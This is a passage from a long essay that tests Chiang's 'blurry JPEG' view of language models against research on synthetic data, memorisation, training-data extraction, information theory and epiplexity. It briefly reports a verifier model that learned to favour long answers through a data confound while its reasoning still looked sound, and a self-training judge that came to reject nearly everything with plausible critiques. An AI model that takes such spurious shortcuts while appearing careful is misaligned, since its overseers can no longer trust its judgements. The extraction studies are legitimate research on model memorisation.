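The photocopier comparison explains some errors well. A network that has seen thousands of dates in similar sentences may well state a wrong one clearly and without qualification. Chiang went too far in saying that an exact match would never come back, since models do reproduce some passages word for word. The comparison is also weaker for the passage about the sock. The average of two pixels is a definite number, but nobody has a formula for the midpoint between a sock and the Declaration. The false room sizes could be checked against the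 original floor plan, whereas the sock passage had no original. Anyone who calls that passage a compression artifact accepts that the process can produce text the web lacked, which step 3 denies.

The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. Its founder, Marcus Hutter, believes that the best way to compress text is to understand it. Chiang illustrates this idea with a file of a million worked examples of arithmetic. He concedes that the greatest compression would probably come from working out the principles of arithmetic and writing a calculator program, which could then reproduce every example in the file and generate any other example as well.

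In the two-part code, the calculator is M, and L(M) is very small. If the examples are sums of two random five-digit numbers, L(D|M) includes about 33 bits for each question but none for the answers, which the calculator computes. The best compression of the file can therefore return correct sums that the file never contained, and it can do so because it compresses well. Chiang applies the same reasoning to physics, where a program that includes the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many of the words on Wikipedia's physics pages.

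Chiang was thus criticizing what the models of the time had learned, not compression itself. GPT-3, on which ChatGPT was based, could add and subtract two-digit numbers but got only about ten per cent of five-digit problems right, and it seemed not to carry the 1. Chiang noted that most of its correct answers were not on the web, so it had not just memorized them, but concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. Whether later models learn a real method of addition has to be tested by experiment. Chiang ends by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. With the file of sums, the compressed copy is a calculator, which is more useful than the original to anyone with a new sum to do.

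### Training on text that models wrote

Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it steadily worse, so the essay also proposes treating a company's willingness to train new models on its old models' output as a sign that the output is good. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's text out of GPT-4's training data. He wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models began to produce output as good as their input.

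Developers now train on such text deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked reasoning written by other models, both late in its basic training and afterwards. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists five synthetic datasets about computer code, totalling about 826 billion tokens, or about 3.5 per cent of the training mix. The largest dataset consists of questions and answers.

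*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes a more direct test. The researchers started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, along with some cookery pages and other documents. One model wrote questions about a passage, and another wrote answers with their reasoning. Together they produced almost 80 billion tokens of text, called SYNTH. The researchers then trained three models of 600 million parameters with the same design and amount of computing. One learned from SYNTH, one from English Wikipedia itself and one from educational documents collected as PDFs.

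The models trained on Wikipedia and on the PDFs could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers gave both extra training in following instructions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The written-out reasoning in SYNTH explains little of this lead. When the researchers removed it and trained again, multiple-choice scores hardly changed and open-ended scores fell by about two points. However, the SYNTH models did much worse than other small open models on tests of broad knowledge of the web, because their source material was so narrow.

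So a model's account of Wikipedia can be better teaching material than Wikipedia. This meets Chiang's condition if the input is only the articles used in the process. But the models that generated SYNTH had learned from far more than Wikipedia, and were trained partly on the output of a leading commercial-scale model. SYNTH passed on some of their knowledge of how to set out an answer or reason through a problem, and the experiment doesn't show that its text was as good as everything the models had learned from. It does show that text generated from a lossy record need not be worse for every purpose than the original text, contrary to the assumption behind Chiang's test.

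Training on model output can also make models worse. *It's All Training* cites work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, on "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on models' output lose variety. For example, suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 tokens, and a model that has counted the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 tokens. There is a 37 per cent chance that the word will not appear. If it doesn't, and the next model learns only by counting those tokens, that model will give the word a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. Neural networks keep some probability on every token, so they lose variety more gradually, but rare material is still the most at risk.

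A narrow recipe for synthetic data can reduce variety even without a long chain. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and it matched the scores of much larger models. *It's All Training* warns that relying on a single template puts such data at risk of a collapse in variety, and notes that later Phi models again included selected web text.

The SYNTH researchers designed their process to avoid both problems. Each question about an article starts from a real passage rather than from earlier generated text. They vary the questions by type, difficulty, language and supposed user. For arithmetic, they change the numbers in a problem and have software recompute the answer. The photocopier comparison doesn't fit a process in which a developer keeps adding original text and checking the answers, because in that comparison each copy comes only from the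 one before.

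## How much training text models store and repeat

A language model's weights are far too small to hold all of its training text, but they do store parts of it word for word. In the weakest sense of "absent", a passage is absent from the data if its exact wording does not appear there. Whether the four-step argument is right in that sense depends on how large the stored parts are and how often a model repeats them in ordinary use.

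### Telling memorisation from good prediction

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store something about that particular passage, beyond what general patterns would predict. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest, a method called extraction. A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2^100. A model that later gives the right number may have stored it or may have calculated it by multiplication.

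A model's output can also match its training text because of the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot told to repeat a line from *Star Trek* will do so, but will repeat a line that was never in its training data just as well. The paper also re-examines a more serious test, which counted a quotation as memorised if researchers could find a shorter prompt that made the model produce it. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, met this standard on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

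Their solution is to run every test a second time on similar text that the model cannot have memorised. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.5 per cent of the older passages and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent recall did not depend on memorising the passages. When the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

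Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim to have extracted training text from a model. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises a study that ignored this minimum and reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. The study counted any match of five consecutive words, and searched for matches in roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by chance in that much text. Cooper accepts that the same models also reproduced some passages hundreds of words long, which chance can't explain.

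### How many bits a parameter can store

Morris and colleagues separated memory from prediction by first training models on text with no patterns to learn. They drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 and arranged them in strings of 64. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2^11 is 2,048, so each string carries 704 bits. No rule helps predict a random token, so a model can get below 11 bits per token only by storing the particular string.

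They trained small models of the same design as GPT-2, ranging from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large collections of these strings. They then used the trained model's predictions to calculate the code length of each collection, and subtracted it from the original 704 bits per string. The difference is the amount the model had stored. Models with enough capacity stored small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the amount stored levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

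The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the researchers represented each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16, this storage limit rose only to about 3.8, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the model under test needs only 110, the 40 bits saved count as memorisation, because good general knowledge of language does not account for them. The researchers trained models on samples of web text with duplicates removed. Memorisation rose with sample size until the sample held more information than the model could store. After that, memorisation fell and the model's predictions of unseen text improved. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every passage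 has to share information between passages and so learns patterns. With the largest samples, the models completed passages from the training text almost exactly as often as passages from outside it.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, argue that memorising does not come first. They invented a small grammar, trained models on some of its sentences and held others back. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no sentences would need 20.9 bits to encode each sentence, compared with 35.4 for a model that treated every token as equally likely. Early in training, the number of bits needed for the training sentences and the held-back sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, the larger models needed fewer than 20.9 bits for the training sentences, which requires memorisation, and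 became worse at predicting the held-back ones.

These results conflict less than they seem. Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues tracked models over very many passes through the same small dataset. In both experiments, models memorised most heavily when they had ample capacity for the data and were trained on it many times. Commercial pretraining mostly uses a huge amount of text for each parameter and repeats little of it, although some passages recur many times.

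The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough limit on how much a real model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If each token is four bytes and compresses at the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, storing it exactly takes about 2.7 bits. A model that used all its capacity for exact storage could therefore hold about 11 billion tokens, or 0.07 per cent of its training text.

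That is a tiny share, but 11 billion tokens is about 8 billion words, enough for 80,000 novels of 100,000 words each. A limit on the total doesn't rule out storing any particular book. The share of the training text that a model can reproduce could also be higher, because a passage that occurs a thousand times in the data needs storing only once.

The calculation takes a figure measured on very small models and applies it to a model 400 times the size of the largest one tested. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test on another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would lower the estimate from 80,000 novels to around 17,000. Lemley and Cooper warn against applying the 3.6-bit figure to language models in general, since it comes from models trained under very different conditions from commercial ones.

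### Whole books

Early experiments by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, on models now several generations old, found that a model is more likely to repeat a passage word for word if the passage occurs many times in the training data, if the model is large, and if the prompt includes more of the text that precedes the passage. Those experiments averaged over many passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked at individual books instead and found very large differences between them.

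The researchers tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They started a new test about every ten characters through each book, giving a model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in 1,000. This standard is demanding because a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87 per cent, on average, 50 times in a row.

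Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, could complete only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the collection. Yet it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a copy of all 304 pages that was 99.2 per cent similar to the original by the researchers' measure. Many of the differences were in formatting or British versus American spelling. It had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel also in its training data.

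Repetition probably explains much of this contrast, since popular books are quoted all over the web. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but Phi 4 could still complete a few passages from one such book, which were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Prompt length also affects how much text can be recovered. The researchers could recover about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

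Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the one-in-1,000 standard. The most likely passage in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* fell short by a factor of about ten trillion. This shows that the models had stored the older books and were not just good at guessing how novels go.

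Commercial models can reproduce books as well. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tried to recover books from four of them, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text.

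Failure to recover a passage doesn't prove that the weights lack it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to passages from a newer Brown book that it had not trained on. Passages making up 68.5 per cent of the older book had higher probabilities than any of Brown's own prose in the newer one, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages had a probability of about 10^-21. At a thousand attempts a second, producing one of them would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

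So "lossy" describes how models store the training text as a whole, but not how they store some parts of it. Lemley and Cooper quote a legal article that proposes amending Chiang's JPEG comparison to say that some parts of the image are blurrier than others and that exactly memorised passages are not blurred at all.

Courts have disagreed about whether weights that can reproduce a work contain a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in GEMA v OpenAI that ChatGPT contained copies of the song lyrics it reproduced. That ruling is under appeal. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. As of August 2026, US courts had not decided the question, though they had generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training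 data. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only when the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented the AI companies in some of these cases.

### How much of a model's ordinary writing is new

Extraction experiments try to make a model repeat its training text, so they can't show how often it does so otherwise. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured this with Pythia, a family of open models with 334 billion tokens of public training text. They had the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, then searched the entire training text for every sequence of tokens in those documents. For comparison, they did the same with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the training text was collected.

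| Length of sequence | Share absent from training text, Pythia | Share absent from training text, people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia produced new pairs of tokens slightly more often than people did, but it repeated long sequences from its training text more often. Many of these were software licences and standard lines of code, including one 64-token sequence that occurs about 45,000 times in the training text. The share of ten-token sequences that were new fell to about 70 per cent when sampling strongly favoured likely tokens.

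Larger Pythia models repeated more training text than smaller ones. Merrill and colleagues measured, at each token, the length of the longest run of text ending there that also appeared in the training data. The average was 6.2 tokens for the largest model, 4.7 for text written by people, and 4.2 for the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. The smallest model produced the worst writing but the most original by this measure, because new wording is easy to produce and much of it is bad.

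In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots of the time ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel blog post or a tutorial, which is closer to how people use models than generating text from Pythia without a prompt. The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text instead and may have missed some matches. Depending on the model, between 7 and 15 per cent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing. Long matches were rare. About 2.5 per cent of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000.

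A string of 50 characters is only eight or nine words, and some matches that long are stock phrases that anybody might use. But human texts contain fewer of these matches than the models' output does. In each of three comparisons, the typical human text contained none. Some people copied far more, and a number of film reviewers had plagiarised so heavily that they raised the average for human reviews above 7 per cent. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events from before the models' training cutoff as for later ones, so common phrasing can't account for all of it.

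*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes a reply from an OLMo model and finds word-for-word matches in several trillion tokens of its training text, in about 4.5 seconds on average. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little copying in any of them. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning and about 1 per cent in its final decision. This difference may mean little, because the decision is much shorter than the reasoning.

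So step 3 is false in the weakest sense of "absent", even for a model's ordinary output, where most of the longer sequences appear nowhere in the training text. But a defender of the argument can reply that changing one word in a copied sentence makes every sequence containing that word new.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, scored texts on a Creativity Index, which is higher when fewer of a text's words belong to sequences that also occur on the web. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2 per cent higher than language models on average, and training on human ratings lowered the models' scores by 30.1 per cent. For fiction, the human lead grew from 52.2 to 102.5 per cent when close paraphrases also counted as matches, which suggests that some of the models' new wording closely paraphrased existing text.

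That is a real weakness in the models Lu and colleagues tested, the latest of which date from 2024, though they were compared with writers such as Hemingway and Dickens, not the average person. The index also measures phrasing, not the information a text contains. A bug report written entirely in stock phrases can describe a fault that nobody had noticed, and new wording can be false. If nobody had written down how Agnes Holt was related to Ruth, a search for matching strings would count "Agnes was Ruth's grandmother" and "Agnes was Ruth's aunt" as equally new, though only the first is true.

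## Whether computation can produce information that its input lacked

A defender of the four-step argument can concede that most of a model's wording is new and fall back on a theorem about information.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorem is the data processing inequality, which formalizes step 2. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, writes it as I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), where W is something uncertain about the world, X is the data, and Y is whatever a procedure produces from X. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about W.

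Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty, and X is a report from a witness who is right nine times in ten. A reader of the report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(X;W) is 0.53 bits. A clerk then copies the report and makes a mistake one time in ten. The copy, Y, agrees with the coin 82 per cent of the time, and I(Y;W) is 0.32 bits. A perfect clerk would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no clerk could do better without seeing the coin or finding another witness.

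The proof adds up the same quantity in two ways:

I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. It is zero because the procedure worked only from X. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;Y) can't exceed I(W;X). Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give this proof for training a model, with the training data as X and the finished weights as Y. They also allow for the random numbers used in training, which make no difference unless something connects them to W.

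This result holds for a network of any size or design, and for any amount of reasoning before the answer. If X includes the prompt, the raters' judgements and the results of tools, it also holds for the products people use.

Shannon's theory defines information in terms of probabilities, but a training set is one particular text. Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed a second theory in the 1960s that measures the information in individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) quotes Kolmogorov's reason for wanting such a measure.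 He thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but found it unclear how to apply them to the information in a single novel.

The matching limit is K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where f is a procedure, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a small constant that doesn't depend on x. One way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and then run the shortest program for f on the result, so the shortest program for f(x) can't be much longer than those two programs together.

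A similar limit applies to the information one text carries about another. The mutual information of x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by printing both with one program instead of two. Leonid Levin proved that a deterministic procedure can't raise this by more than roughly the procedure's own length. A procedure that uses chance can raise it by d bits, but only with a probability of about 2^−d. For example, someone guessing the results of twenty unseen coin tosses has about one chance in a million of getting them all right, and so of gaining 20 bits of information about them. According to *Forbidden Information*, the same limit applies to any combination of computation and chance.

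So the claim is correct for the fourth sense of "absent", which covers facts that have left no trace in the data or the input.

The theorem also limits a model that learns only from its own output. Li and colleagues show that each round of such training can at best preserve the model's information about the task. In a case from their own work, a model judged whether replies met a user's unstated requirements, then trained on its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all, and its criticisms looked plausible every time.

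### Two primes and their product

Neither theory accounts for the work a computation takes. Multiplying the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051 takes four single-digit multiplications and some adding. Recovering them from 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. For two primes of 300 digits each, multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while trying the primes in order takes more than 10^296 divisions. Faster methods exist, but much of the encryption in use relies on nobody having one fast enough to factor such large numbers.

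Shannon's measure doesn't reflect this difference, because the product determines its factors. Kolmogorov's measure gives nearly the same result, because a program that tries every prime is only a few lines long, and the measure doesn't count running time. On both measures, a person who has the product already has the factors, which would be true of an observer with unlimited computing power, but no real observer has that.

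The order of a text matters for the same reason. Suppose a file lists two random 300-digit primes, the smaller one first, and then their product. The primes take about 1,973 bits to encode, and a predictor that can multiply needs no more bits for the product. If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited time still needs 1,973 bits for the whole file, because in Shannon's theory the total doesn't depend on the order. As far as anyone knows, a predictor with limited time would need that many bits for the product and then hundreds more for the factors, which would look largely random to it.

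Zenil and colleagues accept this point. They give factoring and long simulations as examples of computations that reveal consequences "always implicit" in a fixed input. They add that a limit on total information doesn't determine which procedures will find anything useful within it. Their conclusion weakens step 3 considerably, since the same limit applies to every mathematician and search program.

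### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the time limit into account. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X now be a set of data and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that finishes within T and assigns probabilities to the possible data. The best one, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data when P's predictions encode them. This is the two-part code with a time limit added. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best model that runs in time. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, or how much remains unpredictable even with that model.

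Epiplexity is high when a long model predicts the data much better than a short one. A file of randomly generated passwords has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of it treats every possible password as equally likely. A file that repeats one line has little of either.

A pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, shows how the new measure differs from the old ones. If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the output still has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines the whole string. For an observer with limited time and no access to the seed, a good generator's output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy. The computation has made the output unpredictable to that observer, but it has produced almost no epiplexity, so the output looks like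 noise and is no use to someone looking for an insight.

Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much each has learned. Their simplest estimate takes the amount by which the penalty on each token exceeded the final penalty, and adds these amounts up over all of training. For example, if a network's penalty was 5 bits per token for the first million tokens and 3 bits from then on, the estimate would be about 2 million bits. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network along the same course of learning. It usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order. The researchers used the rigorous method to compare large samples of web text, chess games and small photographs. Web text had the most epiplexity and photographs the least. More than 99 per cent of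 the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail.

### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiment uses an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

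Finzi and colleagues tested three rules on rows of 64 cells. They started each row at random and ran it for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early behaviour. They then recorded the row, ran it for another 48 steps and recorded it again. Networks of the type used in language models had to predict the second record from the first.

| Rule | New value of each cell | Result of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
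|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | No progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Kept improving slowly with more computing | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the first record determines the second, so the second adds no information by Shannon's measure. But the networks faced very different tasks. Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out, leaving the original row shifted by 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that a network with limited computing power can do no better than guess. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn how they behave without calculating every step.

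In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows at regular intervals. With little compute, the direct method worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step method worked better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. The researchers think those networks had found the short rule and had enough compute to run it. Learning the patterns helps only an observer that can't simulate the whole row.

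The researchers also trained networks on data with some of the causes hidden. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The program that made the data only had to run the rule forwards. The network behaved as though it tried every combination of the hidden cells and ruled out those that conflicted with the results it had seen so far. With five hidden cells there are 32 combinations, and the computing needed grew exponentially with the number hidden. The paper compares this with a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to reason from the clues.

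These are toy systems, so they don't establish how much a commercial model has learned in this way. But they refute a general principle that step 3 depends on, namely that a model can't contain a procedure that the process behind its data never carried out.

### AlphaZero

The same puzzle arises with AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. It started with the rules, played against itself and adjusted its network according to who won. The finished network had tens of millions of parameters and played better than any person. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and the learning program is also short. By the Kolmogorov limit, the network can therefore contain almost no information beyond the rules, the program and any random numbers drawn during training.

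Finzi and colleagues explain this by comparing AlphaZero with a player that has unlimited time. A short program called minimax can play chess perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. For a player with unlimited time, perfect chess therefore contains very little information, because the rules and a few more lines of code are enough to produce it. But the number of sequences grows so fast that nobody can run the program to completion. AlphaZero's network is a large, imperfect substitute that a computer can run, and producing it took an enormous amount of calculation. We can say the network contains nothing new because the rules implied its contents only if we ignore that calculation.

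AlphaZero is not a language model. Also, as Zenil and colleagues stress, the rules of chess determine who has won. The program generated its own games but had no influence over what counted as a win, unlike the judge that trained on its own verdicts. Its success therefore can't be assumed to carry over to subjects that have no comparable rules for determining success.

Several of the theorems behind epiplexity assume that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. Even with that assumption, the paper proves only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, so squaring the length would double the guaranteed amount. The much larger figures for real data are estimates from trained networks.

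High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee success on a new task. The researchers trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. The second format is harder, because the network has to infer moves that could have led to the position, and it gave higher epiplexity. After some extra training on new tasks, the networks trained on the second format were clearly better at judging which side had the better position, but they only matched the others on chess puzzles. A network may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a later task.

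None of this violates the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about the data's source. A network that has mastered rule 54 or chess still has no information about how a coin landed in a locked room.

### What a check adds

Proposing an answer is separate from checking it, and the information gained from checking can be calculated. Suppose that exactly one of 2^20 (1,048,576) candidate answers is correct and that all are equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂(2^20), or 20 bits. Suppose also that a verifier can tell whether any candidate is correct. When a candidate passes, all 20 bits of uncertainty are removed, but if the first candidate fails, only about a millionth of a bit is removed, because more than a million candidates remain.

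Zenil and colleagues calculate the average gain in an equivalent case, a row of n cells with a single 1 hidden among the 0s. After inspecting b cells, the observer has gained an average of log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits. With 2^20 cells, that comes to 0.02 bits after 1,024 cells, 10.5 bits after half of them and 20 bits after all of them. The row contained the position of the 1 from the beginning, but the observer had to inspect cells to learn it.

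The total is 20 bits whether the candidates come from an expert, a language model or a random-number generator, but the source affects how many checks are needed. If a model's training lets it narrow the field to 1,024 candidates that include the right one, the model has supplied 10 bits and the verifier has to supply the other 10. That takes at most 1,024 checks, instead of more than a million. If 1,024 of the 2^20 candidates are acceptable, finding one of them takes only 10 bits, and Li and colleagues point out that a verifier needs no bits to choose between them. A model that has to imitate one particular reference answer must learn another 10 bits that have no bearing on correctness.

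Let S be the verifier's verdicts. Li and colleagues extend the data processing inequality to include them, and in the letters used above the limit becomes

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W) + I(S;W|X)

The new term is the information about W that the verdicts add to the data. Random sampling can't add any itself, but it gives the verifier varied candidates to choose from. Reinforcement learning can then incorporate the results of those choices into the model's weights.

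However, observation and proof checking contribute in different ways. Unlocking the room and looking at the coin is an observation, and it adds a bit that no calculation could have supplied. Running a proof checker involves no observation. If the data already include the axioms and the rules of proof, an observer with unlimited time could predict every verdict, so the new term in the inequality is zero. Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the signals that add information. That is right for any learner with limited time, but on Shannon's measure a proof checker adds information only when the data don't already determine its verdicts. Zenil and colleagues distinguish computing, which gives access to what existing evidence implies, from measurement, which changes the evidence.

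Verifiers also make mistakes, which matter more when there are many candidates. If one wrong answer in every thousand passes, about 1,049 wrong answers pass along with the right one, and the verifier has supplied only about 10 of the 20 bits. Li and colleagues describe a worse failure in a model they were training to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all their correct examples came from one family of models, which wrote long solutions, and all the incorrect ones came from another, which wrote short ones. The model they were training learned to prefer long answers, though its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. The problem went away when the researchers balanced the examples.

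Generating and checking many candidates helps models most where checks are quick and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. When each check takes a month of laboratory work, a million candidates are of little use, and the quality of the candidates matters far more.

### Whether the results were "implicit in the data"

A defender can reply that the factors were implicit in the product and good chess in the rules, so the computer only brought out what was already there. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a similar objection, that machines can never surprise anybody. He traced it to the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. He wrote that people who forget this assumption is false conclude that "there is no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

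If everything that follows from a text counts as present in it, then the theorems mathematicians have proved from the usual axioms were already present in those axioms, which fit on a page, and proving them added nothing. In one widely used cryptographic system, a person publishes a public key that contains the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Under the defender's meaning of "present", publishing the public key would also publish the private key, so the system would protect nobody.

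The limit also applies to people. A mathematician who reads axioms and writes a proof is processing data, and the inequality doesn't depend on whether neurons or chips do the processing. Levin applied the idea to Kurt Gödel's discovery that no program can consistently settle every statement of arithmetic, and showed that chance can't get around this result either, except with negligible probability. This wasn't obvious, because coin tosses almost always produce a string with no short description, which no short program can do. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Levin, who describes the missing information as a kind of password about which little can be guessed "no matter what methods are allowed".

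That phrase goes slightly further than the theorems, which cover computation, chance and mixtures of the two. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026) presents the broader principle as a postulate that the objects mathematical theories consider carry little information about any sequence specified by a mathematical property. Someone who believes that human insight is neither computation nor chance could reject the postulate, but they would then need evidence that people have such a faculty, and the data processing inequality can't provide it.

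A better reply is that people observe the world as well as think about it. *Photons = Tokens* makes this case, describing models as closed systems that depend on humans to run experiments, record observations and correct errors. That description is fair for a network with fixed weights and an empty prompt. But the difference between people and models here is one of access to instruments. A person shut in a library in 2024 would be just as ignorant of the experiments of 2025, and a model that receives readings from an instrument is no longer closed.

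The defender could also say that computation can derive unstated consequences but that language models are bad at it. That may be true of a given model and problem, but it is a claim about ability, which no theorem about information can settle.

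## Whether models learn rules or repeat examples

Researchers can most easily tell whether a network has learned a rule when the network is small enough to analyze completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with a small network that learned a kind of addition.

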